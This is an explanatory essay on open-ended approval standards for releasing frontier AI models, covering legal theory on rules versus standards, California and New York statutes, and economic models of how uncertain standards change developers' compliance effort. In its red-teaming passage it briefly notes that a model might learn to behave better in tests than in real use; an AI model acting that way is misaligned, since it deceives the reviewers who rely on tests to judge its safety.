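# Open-ended approval standards for frontier AI releases and how developers respond to them

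## What an open-ended approval standard is

An open-ended approval standard requires a product to meet a broad goal, such as "acceptable risk", before its maker may release it. An official decides what the goal means only when applying it to a particular product. In AI policy, the products are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability that exists when developers build them.

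Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, run its own tests, and now needs a government official's approval to release it. Some US developers were in a similar position in 2026. The developer's staff may know the wording of the standard the official will apply, but they don't know which test results would meet it or whether another month of testing would change the official's decision from no to yes. They therefore have to guess when deciding how much to test, how long to wait and whether to apply at all.

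### Approval regulation and its neighbours

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation by two features that must occur together. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The definition is modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sees a drug company's clinical trials as they proceed and can refuse to approve the drug when they end.

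Several other kinds of regulation have only one of these features, or neither. As *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out, many governments make a business pay a fee or fill in a form before it may sell anything, but this produces no test data to judge. Registration similarly requires the developer only to tell the government that a model exists. The FDA itself mostly just inspects food, without deciding beforehand which foods may go on sale. Under a disclosure duty, the developer hands over information and carries on. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain large models to report test results but gave no official the power to block a release because of them. The EU AI Act makes firms assess high-risk AI systems against standards before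 putting them into use, which Carpenter and Ezell also distinguish from approval. An auditor can criticise a developer's safety work but cannot normally stop a launch. Liability applies only after harm has happened, when a court makes the developer pay for it.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the pairing matters because the regulator probably has a higher bar for release than the firm does, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Most of the cost then comes from the tests rather than the official's decision. They base this on formal models of drug approval, so it is a prediction about AI developers rather than a finding.

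### The six parts of an approval gate

An approval gate has six parts: what triggers review, the criterion for approval, who must prove what, the evidence the regulator accepts, the time limit for review, and the remedy after refusal. A part is fixed if the developer can know its content before acting, and open if an official decides it case by case. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Part | Fixed | Open |
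|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation | Any model an official considers important enough |
| Criterion | A score below a stated limit on a named test | "Acceptable risk" |
| Burden of proof | The developer must prove every item on a list | The official decides who must prove what |
| Evidence | A listed set of tests and documents | Whatever the reviewers find convincing |
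| Review clock | 60 days, after which the developer may release | No deadline, or one the official can restart |
| Remedy | Written reasons and an appeal with a time limit | A new application if the official invites one |

A regime can set a numerical threshold for which models need approval before it sets the criteria for approving them. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes such a regime, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Any model that a developer plans to train with more than some large amount of computation enters the process. During training, the regulator and the developer draw up what Salvador calls a Certification Basis, in which the regulator lists the requirements for releasing that particular model and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. The developer knows from the start that it faces review, but learns what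 it has to show only once training is under way. The requirements are then quite specific, whereas a developer under a regime with the same threshold and no such list would have to guess until the day of the decision. A regime could also do the reverse, letting an official review any model but requiring the official to pass every one that scores below a published limit.

Even a numerical trigger leaves some decisions to judgment. Carpenter and Ezell note that people can change a model's risk after its release by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower data) or by building software around it, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new model that needs another review. This is easier for drug regulators because they regulate a molecule. Salvador says one of the main difficulties with his own scheme is that a computation threshold may fail to filter out safe models.

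The definitions differ slightly on the burden of proof. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes approval regulation as licensing in which the company must demonstrate safety before it gets permission, and Salvador's definition includes the same requirement. Carpenter and Ezell require only that the regulator decide on the basis of the test data. The difference matters when the tests are inconclusive, because doubt leads to refusal if the developer must prove safety, but to release if the regulator must prove danger. Such doubt is likely to be common with frontier models, because nobody knows how to assign a probability to many of the possible harms.

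The evidence requirements can be long and exact even when the criterion is general. Carpenter reports that an FDA application for the riskiest class of medical devices must include laboratory results on matters such as toxicology, wear and shelf life, as well as clinical data, including patient complaints and tables covering every individual subject. The accepted evidence can also change while the wording of the criterion stays the same. In some areas of medicine, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as tumour growth that stand in for survival and can be taken much earlier. Carpenter and Ezell mention this as a case of a regulator learning, but it also means that a firm could need quite different trials to satisfy the same legal phrase in different decades.

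For AI, the evidence requirement may stay open-ended even if the drafters of a law want to fix it. A common test is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell object that red-teamers tend to look for failures that humans have already imagined, and that training might teach a model to behave better in tests than in use. A reviewer aware of these objections can reasonably want more evidence even after a good result.

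A review clock consists of a period and a rule for what happens when the period ends. According to Salvador, the FDA had 60 days to deny a drug application under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and 180 days under the 1962 amendments, and a review team now has 6 to 10 months. Under the 1938 Act, a drug could go on sale if the agency did not respond in time, but since 1962 the company has needed approval, so silence keeps the drug off the market. For a developer whose model may be out of date within a year, ten months without an answer under the later rule would be hard to distinguish from a refusal.

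A statute can combine an open-ended criterion with a right of appeal, but the criterion weakens that right. If the official must approve every model that meets listed conditions, a refused developer can argue in court that its model meets them. The developer has much less basis for a challenge if the official may refuse on any ground that seems good. Mark and Scher consider due-process objections to approval regulation negligible in the United States, but they still advise regulators to state what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop a model and when it begins, because a legal claim to fair procedure generally depends on having more than a hope of getting the benefit.

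### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers usually call a fixed criterion a "rule" and an open one a "standard". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards. He mainly compares their costs (rules typically cost more to write, standards more to interpret and apply), but he also notes that either can be simple or complicated. A one-line speed limit and a test protocol with 400 steps are both rules. "Be safe" is a simple standard, and a statute that tells an official to weigh twenty factors is a complicated one. The length of an approval regime's requirements therefore doesn't show whether a developer can predict the decision.

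*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "principle" for what Kaplow calls a "standard", and illustrates how principles differ from rules with the example of driving on a motorway. A driver who must stay under 70 miles per hour can check the speedometer, but one who must drive at "a reasonable speed" has to work out what that means, and somebody else later judges whether the driver got it right. According to the paper, regulators typically have little discretion under rules and a lot under principles. Discretion here means an official's freedom to choose among outcomes that the law or procedure leaves open. An open criterion is its most obvious source, but an official who can waive a rule or delay an application for a year also has discretion.

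The motorway example fits approval regulation imperfectly, because the driver is judged only after acting, and perhaps after causing a crash. With an approval gate, the judgment comes before release, and so before most of the possible harm to the public, but after the developer has paid for training and testing. Salvador put the training cost of the most capable models at over a hundred million dollars in 2024.

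Actual legal wordings fall along a line from fixed to open:

- A numerical limit, such as 70 miles per hour.
- "Safe and effective", the test for new drugs in the United States.
- "Adequate protection" of public health and safety, the phrase in US nuclear law under which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.
- "Unreasonable risk", the phrase in the US statute on toxic chemicals.
- A decision with no published criterion at all.

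The ends of the line are clear enough, but the order of the three phrases in the middle is debatable because it depends on practice as much as on wording. "Safe" is very vague, but drug companies can work with it because regulators and scientists have spent decades agreeing on how to measure things like liver damage, as Carpenter and Ezell describe. "Adequate protection" doesn't specify a level of protection either, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued regulations and detailed guidelines that operators follow to get a licence. If a legislature copied "safe and effective" into an AI statute, the phrase would be much closer to the open end of the line than it is for drugs, because it would have none of that practice behind it.

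### Over-compliance, under-compliance and unpredictability

Schuett and colleagues list several possible effects of principles, which are largely open-ended criteria: firms may over-comply or under-comply, depending on their risk profiles, and regulators may become biased or arbitrary. They do not measure these effects. Doing so is difficult, and it helps to define each effect precisely.

For a given model, let *e* be the effort the developer puts into testing, paperwork and waiting, and let *m* be the least effort the regulator would have accepted. Over-compliance means *e* > *m*. Under-compliance means *e* < *m*, and includes developers that give up on approval or avoid the regime. Unpredictability concerns only *m*, and means the regulator would demand different amounts of effort for models that are alike in every way relevant to the decision.

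If the regulator would have accepted eight weeks of testing, a developer that spent twelve over-complied and one that spent five under-complied. The regime is unpredictable if the regulator would accept eight weeks for one model but require fourteen for a nearly identical one, even if both developers guess correctly. Unpredictability is different from strictness, since a regulator that refuses every model is perfectly predictable.

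Outsiders almost never see *m*, because it is a counterfactual. An approval after twelve weeks shows only that *m* was at most twelve, and a refusal after five shows only that it was more than five. If the developer never applied, there is no decision to infer anything from. So even many approved applications with expensive tests do not establish over-compliance, because the regulator may have wanted every one of those tests.

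Establishing it would require separate evidence about *m*. Reviewers might have approved a comparable model with less testing, or their records might show which tests they relied on and which they ignored. Researchers could also give reviewers a real application with some of the tests removed and see whether the decision changes. Attributing the extra effort to the open standard also requires evidence of what the developer would have done under a clear standard, since companies also test heavily to avoid lawsuits or protect their reputations. Calling the effort defensive compliance, which is over-compliance meant to protect the firm from refusal or blame, requires evidence of purpose as well. Internal documents would be the best source, while spending mostly on things reviewers can see would be weaker evidence.

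Refusals are the visible part of under-compliance, but probably not the largest. The rest consists of models that developers shelved, launched only in other countries, released without applying, or kept just below the trigger. Carpenter and Ezell worry most about this part, because a regulator may never learn that an unreported model exists, and because countries where compliance costs less may attract the laboratories. A cluster of models slightly under a computation threshold would suggest under-compliance, but a single shelved model would not, since a company may drop a model simply because it performs badly.

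Measuring unpredictability requires comparing similar applications, which is hard when developers release only a few frontier models a year and the models differ. Some differences in treatment are also deliberate. Schuett and colleagues note that principles allow a regulator to treat firms differently because of their compliance history, so a developer with a bad record might justifiably get more questions. The cleanest test would be to give the same application to two review teams who do not confer. Another would be to ask well-informed people to forecast decisions before they come out. If their forecasts do no better than the overall approval rate, developers can learn very little from the criterion.

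A single developer can also show more than one effect at once, because its effort covers several kinds of work. It might write far more documentation than the reviewers need but do too little to protect the model from theft. We also can't conclude from these effects whether the public is better off, because *m* is what the regulator would accept, and the regulator can be wrong about how much testing a model needs. If it accepts too little testing, a developer that over-complies may be doing roughly the right amount.

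## Why the criterion is left open, and the case for fixed rules

A legislature that wants predictable decisions can write the criterion for releasing a frontier model into a statute, but it then has to pay for the research behind the criterion, find a majority for it and rewrite it when the models change. Legislatures often settle for a phrase like "unreasonable risk" instead, partly because it takes less money and effort and partly because they don't know what the right rule is.

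### How many releases it takes to pay for a rule

As Kaplow describes, most of the cost of a rule comes at the start, while much of the cost of a standard recurs with every use. This favours rules for situations that come up often and look alike, and standards for rare or varied ones.

Suppose a testing rule for frontier models costs $20 million more to write than the words "acceptable risk", because the regulator has to fund research on which tests work. Suppose also that the rule saves $1 million per release in legal advice, unnecessary tests and review time. (All of these figures are invented.) If *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the saving per release and *n* the number of releases before the rule goes out of date, the rule pays for itself when

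*n* × *s* > *F*

In this example, the rule breaks even after 20 releases. If it becomes obsolete after 10, it recovers only half its cost, however well the regulator wrote it. If developers release eight covered models a year, the rule has to last two and a half years to break even.

Nobody knows how long a rule will last. If there is a chance *p* after each release that the rule will be useless for the next one, it lasts 1/*p* releases on average, so in this example it's worth writing only if *p* is below 5%. The rule must also last longer if the models vary widely. If half of them are so unusual that officials must review them individually anyway, the average saving falls to $500,000 per release and the rule must last 40 releases to break even.

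The result depends heavily on the saving per release. A developer that has already paid for training may lose far more than $1 million if it guesses wrong and has to wait. At a saving of $10 million per release, the same rule breaks even after two releases. The small number of frontier releases therefore favours an open standard only if uncertainty costs each developer fairly little.

The arithmetic also leaves out safety. If a rule lets through one model that a competent official would have stopped, and the model does $100 million of damage, that mistake cancels the savings from 100 releases. But rules can also improve safety. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that can look up a required security measure may adopt it, whereas one that has to guess may never think of it. A rule could therefore improve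 safety more than an official's judgment would, even if the official would have chosen slightly better requirements.

### Precise rules that miss their purpose

In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting commercial airliners. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), uses this rule to show that precision has several parts, which tend to conflict. He wants a rule to be transparent (everyone understands its words the same way), accessible (people can apply it without much effort) and congruent (it produces the results the policymaker wanted).

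Diver supposes that the policymaker wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of training a replacement. He then compares three wordings. Mandatory retirement at 60 is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many safe and experienced pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to match the purpose, but people will disagree about whom it covers. Detailed tables of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use.

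AI regulators have much the same options as aviation regulators. A limit on the computation used in training is like an age limit for pilots, because it is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Both fields use the phrase "unreasonable risk". A test protocol with hundreds of steps would correspond to the medical tables for pilots. However, doctors know a good deal about how eyesight and heart disease affect pilots, and much less is known about the equivalent for AI models.

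Compromises between these wordings are of limited help. A regulator can soften a strict rule by granting waivers, but Diver points out that handling the requests may take up many of the resources the rule was meant to save. It can also add a list of factors, such as a pilot's age, skill and alertness, to an open standard, but he thinks this adds little transparency unless the regulator also says what each factor means and how much weight it carries. The same would apply to an AI statute that required an official to consider a model's capabilities, safeguards and intended users. The developer would know what to cover in its application, but not how good the safeguards had to be.

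Diver also explains why criteria for licences tend to be vaguer than prohibitions. A prohibition is meant to guide the public, who must be able to understand it. A licensing criterion mainly helps officials predict how an applicant will behave, and this is often too complicated for a simple test, as when a regulator decides whether to let a new competitor into a market. Licence applications are also relatively rare. Driving licences are an exception because there are so many of them and each matters little to society, so clear tests save a lot of work. Frontier models are at the other extreme, with few applications and possibly large social consequences.

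Politics is another reason the criterion is left open. According to Diver, agreement becomes harder to reach as the number of rulemakers and the differences in their values grow, so legislatures and other collective bodies favour open phrases. Members who would never agree on an acceptable probability of disaster can all vote to prohibit "unreasonable risk". An official then has to settle their disagreement later, while a particular company waits for a decision.

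There is a good deal of resistance to open-ended standards in American administrative law. Diver cites an Oregon case in which a court stopped a liquor licensing board from refusing further applications until it had written rules explaining its "public interest" standard. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, generally favours precision in rulemaking and has recommended it to agencies dealing with securities, immigration, parole and banking. It advised the Securities and Exchange Commission to state as rules, as far as feasible, the policies it was already applying in individual cases. That is easier than inventing rules from nothing, but it requires past decisions, which a new AI regulator wouldn't have.

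### What a rule for frontier models would have to contain

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet yet. A drug regulator can identify the product, the firm responsible for it and the trials in progress. It also has a good idea of what might go wrong, and trials can include enough patients to estimate how often it does.

Frontier AI has no equally clear unit to regulate. Regulators learn about a medical product by pooling data, for example from thousands of patients with the same hip implant. But if a customer fine-tunes a model and connects it to other software, an incident involving that version may be poor evidence about the original. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that trained it, and may know too little about the model to test it properly. A rule would have to settle which company needs approval, what the approval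 covers, and when a modified model needs a new one.

The harms also lack known probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell cite the economist Frank Knight's distinction between ordinary risk and the kind of uncertainty in which we can list the possible events but not say how likely they are. They suspect AI is worse, because some of its harms may not be on anyone's list. They compare it to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A statute could forbid any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack, but no developer could show that its model met the limit. A maximum score on a test would be measurable, but the legislature would have to trust that the score tracks the danger.

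Finally, regulators may find it hard to observe AI development. A secret drug is difficult to sell, since insurers generally pay only for recognised products from recognised providers. But developers can train a model without announcing it, and a model may do harm before release if somebody steals it. Operators of large datacentres might notice big training runs, but close supervision can require a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Even drug companies fall behind on work they have promised to regulators. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

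Hidden development would undermine any approval regime, so it doesn't count against fixed rules in particular. The missing probabilities are a stronger reason to leave the criterion open, but an official applying "unreasonable risk" doesn't know them either. The official's advantage is being able to examine a particular model and its test results, instead of writing one limit for every model that developers might build in the next few years.

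Carpenter and Ezell don't think they have shown that approval is impossible. They note that US drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block new ones. Review before sale began only in the 1930s.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic that FAA-style approval would fit AI development. Salvador argues that frontier developers all build models in roughly the same order: design, a few months of expensive training, testing, release and monitoring. Aircraft makers follow a similar sequence, and the FAA places its approval gates between the stages. He also expects few applications, because a threshold such as 10^26 computational operations would exclude all but the most capable models. A regulator could then examine each application quickly and thoroughly.

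Salvador's reply answers the worry about observing development better than the worry about probabilities. Salvador himself says it will be hard to write a complete list of safety requirements and to design experiments that show each one has been met. By Kaplow's reasoning, a small pool of applicants also makes individual review affordable and leaves fewer cases over which to spread the cost of writing a fixed rule. So the reply is a good argument that approval is workable, but a weak one for deciding the criterion in advance.

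Salvador warns that the pool may grow, because better algorithms could take many more companies past the threshold and leave the regulator with too many applications. To show how fast the field moves, he notes that in late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If applications multiplied, the case for fixed rules would be stronger, because each rule would cover more decisions.

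### What California and New York enacted

California's legislature reworded the developer's duty in SB 1047 several times. The version State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 exempted a developer from most of the bill's safety requirements if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. Later drafts required "reasonable assurance" against serious harm, and amendments in August 2024 replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care".

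All three phrases are open, but some would give a developer more guidance than others. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary test in negligence law, so lawyers could look to a long line of court decisions about what careful people do, though none of those decisions is about a frontier model. There was more established practice for applying the phrase than for applying "reasonable assurance", but much less than there is for deciding whether a drug is "safe".

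The version the legislature passed also barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. No official had to agree before release, so this was not approval regulation. The attorney general would have enforced the bill in court. Early drafts created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' certifications, but the August amendments removed it.

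Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main complaint was about its numerical trigger, not its open standard for release. The trigger covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. In Diver's terms, he objected to a transparent rule because it wasn't congruent.

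SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, has no release standard. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

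The statute fixes the paperwork and the deadlines but lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds. Because developers must follow the frameworks they publish, a vague promise can become enforceable once the company makes it specific. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the wording vague. The public learns more than before, but no state official decides whether the risk is low enough for release.

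New York came closer to keeping a standard for release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The definition of critical harm included a threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage. The bill gave no number for the likelihood of harm, so a developer could not tell how small the chance had to be for a release to be lawful.

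Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amendments enacted in 2026 replaced much of the text with requirements similar to California's and dropped the release bar. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, but the Act doesn't specify what level of risk rules out a release.

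Both states, then, fixed what developers must disclose and left the companies to decide on release, so neither chose between a fixed and an open criterion. This avoids the uncertainty of an approval requirement, but it also leaves a federal official who wants to stop a release without a state criterion to adopt.

### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

Schuett and colleagues propose that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, though some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and third parties would closely watch how developers comply, and governments would urgently build up regulatory capacity. The regime would probably become more rule-based over time. Schuett and colleagues accept that rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but worry that early rules would go out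 of date or encourage box-ticking.

They state seven assumptions behind this advice, and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if people dispute them:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
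- Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at setting detailed rules.
- Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

The laws in force in 2026 are some evidence about the state of knowledge, or at least about legislators' view of it. SB 53 makes developers define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, which would be an odd choice if legislators believed experts already agreed on them. It also requires developers to describe how they use national, international and industry standards, but it doesn't set a test that every model must pass. These choices fit the view that the risks are poorly understood and the safety practices immature. They don't prove it, since the companies also lobbied on these bills and prefer to write their own requirements.

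Developers still have the most direct access to their models, so they remain well placed to invent safety measures. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, now tests frontier models too, which weakens the assumption that regulators have limited access, at least for the federal government. California's officials mostly receive documents and incident reports under SB 53, which are a much poorer basis for judging a model than running it.

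The conflict between developers' incentives and the public interest looks as real as it did when Schuett and colleagues wrote. The basic reason, according to Salvador, is that a developer collects most of the reward from a successful release, while a large-scale accident would mostly hurt other people. SB 53 reflects the same concern by protecting employees who report serious dangers and forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If developers can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly, how well it works depends on the oversight that comes with it.

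The case for an open-ended standard depends heavily on the assumption that regulators can judge developers' methods well. Assessing is plausibly easier than writing rules, because an assessor sees an actual model, can ask for more evidence and can compare several companies' methods, whereas a rule's author has to anticipate models that don't exist yet. But the assessor also needs to notice what the developer has left out. An agency that lacks the expertise to write a good test may also be unable to spot a bad one, and a field with only a few developers offers few comparisons.

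In 2026 the US government began acting as an assessor. Officials intervened in particular releases between April and July, and Executive Order 14409 provides for review before release. This shows that officials are willing to judge individual models, but not whether they judge them well. Some mistaken approvals may eventually come to light, if an approved model causes harm that the reviewers should have foreseen. Mistaken refusals are harder to detect, because a model kept off the market has no record of safe use. A few months of decisions about a handful of models can't settle whether officials are better at judging practices than at writing rules.

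Schuett and colleagues also recommend building regulatory capacity alongside the principles. If a government starts requiring approval before it hires experts, developers face an open standard when officials are least able to explain it. Fixed rules wouldn't necessarily be better at that point, since the same inexperienced officials would have to write them.

The largest developers can afford lawyers and extra tests, and US companies kept releasing frontier models during 2026, so the uncertainty didn't halt the industry. But the assumption that developers can handle uncertainty is more demanding at an approval gate than under the general oversight that Schuett and colleagues describe. A developer that misreads a principle while its product is on sale can often correct its practices and carry on, whereas the same mistake at a gate can keep a finished model off the market for months. A smaller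 company may run out of money before it learns what the regulator wanted.

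## How an uncertain standard changes what a developer spends

A developer that can't tell what a regulator will accept may do much more safety work than it needs to, or hardly any. John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed that the same uncertainty can lead to either. They discussed the legal side in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), worked through the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They were writing about courts that punish harmful behaviour afterwards, but their argument needs only small changes to apply to a regulator that must approve a model before release.

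### Why uncertainty can push effort either way

One example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway chooses how much to spend on spark arresters, and a court later decides whether it took reasonable care. If the railway knows how much care the court will require, and that standard balances the costs and benefits of extra care, it will do exactly what the court requires. Doing less would make it liable for the damage, and doing more would gain it nothing.

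If the railway has to guess the standard, it has a reason to be extra careful, because each further precaution makes the court a little less likely to find against it. But it also has a reason to be careless, because the court may be lenient and leave the neighbours to bear the damage.

To compare these incentives, let *r* be the risk the railway takes, *L*(*r*) the expected damage, and *F*(*r*) the probability that the court finds the railway liable for all of it. Let *r*₀ be the level of risk that is best for society, and let a prime (′) mean the increase from taking slightly more risk. At *r*₀, the railway's gain from taking slightly more risk is

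[1 − *F*(*r*₀)] × *L*′(*r*₀) − *F*′(*r*₀) × *L*(*r*₀)

The expression before the minus sign is the extra damage that the railway expects other people to pay for. The expression after it is the increased chance of liability multiplied by the whole bill. The railway over-complies if the difference is negative and under-complies if it is positive.

As an invented example, suppose the expected damage at *r*₀ is $10 million, one more unit of risk adds $1 million, and the court has a 50% chance of finding the railway liable. On average, the railway avoids paying $0.5 million of the added damage. If the extra unit raises the chance of liability by 10 percentage points, the railway also expects to pay $1 million more because of that higher chance, so it over-complies. If courts vary so much that the extra unit raises the chance by only 2 points, the higher chance adds only $0.2 million, which is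 less than the $0.5 million the railway avoids, so it under-complies.

Calfee and Craswell show that a railway may take too much or too little care even if the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. Under-compliance is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero, because the expected damage is then small and liability is little threat. This would be worrying for rare catastrophes if liability were the only control. But a developer who needs approval loses the release if the regulator refuses, no matter how small the expected harm.

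Over-compliance also depends on the penalty for narrowly missing the standard. If a railway that narrowly breaks the standard pays only for the damage beyond what the standard allowed, it pays almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty then leads only to under-compliance. An approval gate makes that penalty severe, because a developer that falls slightly short can't release its model, at least for a while.

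The closest case in their paper is a fixed fine, which is the same however badly someone breaks the standard. They calculate that the right fine equals the extra harm from slightly more risk, divided by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. The cost of a refusal depends mostly on what the developer would have earned from the release, and nobody sets it by this formula. A developer may therefore do more safety work on a lucrative model than on an equally dangerous one that would earn less.

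### A model of an approval gate

Suppose a developer chooses an amount of safety effort *x*, which includes testing, safeguards and paperwork, and pays *c* for each unit. The regulator approves the model if *x* reaches a bar that the developer can't see. The developer's beliefs about the bar follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means the developer is less sure. If the regulator refuses, the developer loses *D*, which is mainly the profit it would have made. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ((*x* − μ)/σ) is the chance that the bar is no higher than *x*. The developer wants to make its expected cost as small as possible:

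*c* × *x* + *D* × (1 − Φ((*x* − μ)/σ))

This is its spending on safety plus the loss from a refusal multiplied by the chance of one.

Let *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ, which measures how many standard deviations above the average bar the developer aims, and let φ(*z*) be the height of the bell curve at that point. One more unit of effort costs *c*. It raises the chance of approval by φ(*z*)/σ, which is worth *D* × φ(*z*)/σ to the developer. The developer should keep going until the cost and the benefit are equal, which gives

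φ(*z*) = *c*σ/*D*

A bell curve is symmetric about its centre, so this equation generally has one positive and one negative solution. The developer shouldn't stop at the negative one, because a little more effort there would be worth more than it costs. A developer that makes a serious attempt therefore aims above the average bar. It must still compare that plan with *x* = 0, which means doing no safety work and hoping for a very lenient reviewer.

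The table uses the illustrative values *c* = 1, *D* = 100 and μ = 50, which we can read as millions of dollars.

| σ | Best serious effort | Chance of approval | Expected cost of that effort | Expected cost of no effort | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known bar) | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100 | Meets the bar exactly |
| 5 | 60 | 98% | 62 | 100 | Aims above the average bar |
| 20 | 74 | 88% | 86 | 99 | Aims well above it |
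| 30 | 73 | 77% | 95 | 95 | Almost indifferent |
| 35 | 68 | 70% | 98 | 92 | Gives up |

Under moderate uncertainty, this developer spends nearly 50% more than the average bar requires and still has a 12% chance of refusal. Its effort peaks at about 74 when σ is about 24, then drops suddenly from about 73 to zero just above σ = 30. A regulator that kept making its standard slightly vaguer could therefore see little change in applications for some time, then a collapse in their quality.

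The developer gives up at σ = 35 only because an application with no safety work still has an 8% chance of approval. If the regulator automatically rejected such applications, doing nothing would cost the full 100, and a serious attempt would be slightly better, at about 98. The bell curve is also least believable here, because it implies that some reviewers would accept anything.

Raising the bar does more damage when the developer is uncertain where it is. A developer that knows the bar will meet it at any level up to 100, but at σ = 20 it gives up once the average bar passes about 64. Calfee and Craswell similarly find that tightening an uncertain standard can reduce compliance under some conditions.

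They also show that a company that dislikes risk has a stronger incentive to over-comply, because it will pay more to avoid liability. This applies only partly to approval. At σ = 20, a developer that makes a serious attempt has a 12% chance of losing both its safety spending and the release, which together are worth about 174. A small company that couldn't survive that loss might prefer an almost certain loss of 100.

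Uncertainty is generally bad for the developer as well. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) point out in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a company gains nothing by exceeding a legal standard by a wide margin but loses when it falls short. They use this to explain why large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will even accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. In the table, a developer facing σ = 20 would rather meet a known bar of 80 than an uncertain one that averages 50.

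In one exception relevant to approval, Baker and Raskolnikov find that risk-neutral companies benefit from more uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. In the table, a wider spread similarly helps a developer that has given up, because a careless application is more likely to be approved. A company that expects a refusal and has spent little on its application has little to lose from an unpredictable regulator. This is less true of a developer that has already paid for a large training run and months of tests.

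*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls the theory of uncertainty and deterrence ambiguous and largely undeveloped, and argues that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions and greater private gains. In the model, lower uncertainty also leads to more compliance if we measure compliance by the chance of approval. Reducing σ from 20 to 5 raises the developer's chance of approval from 88% to 98%, even though its spending falls from 74 to 60.

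Laboratory experiments have found a broadly similar pattern. People who had to choose an activity level before learning the legal limit, which varied randomly, over-complied when it varied a little and under-complied when it varied a lot. Other experiments suggest a cause that the model leaves out: people interpret ambiguous rules in their own favour when obeying them is costly. Lawyers may not make companies behave better than these subjects, since *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance.

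### If the developer can apply again

The model so far lets the developer apply only once. Suppose instead that the developer can apply twice, the bar stays the same, and a first refusal adds a delay cost of 10. At σ = 20, its best plan is to apply with an effort of about 60, which succeeds 69% of the time, and to increase its effort to about 88 if the regulator refuses. Its chance of failing both times is 3%, and its expected cost falls from 86 to about 75. The developer no longer has to prepare for a strict reviewer at the start, because it can first find out whether it has one.

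This works only if the developer learns something about the bar from the first refusal. If reviewers are inconsistent, each application may face a new bar, and the developer can resubmit the same model. With unlimited applications and a cost of 10 per refusal, its best effort is about 47, slightly below the average bar, and it can expect one or two refusals before it succeeds. Whether σ reflects the developer's ignorance of a fixed bar or a regulator that changes its mind matters only when the developer can apply more than once. In that case, the developer does more work after each refusal if the bar is fixed but can reapply without doing any if the bar changes.

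### Effort that impresses reviewers

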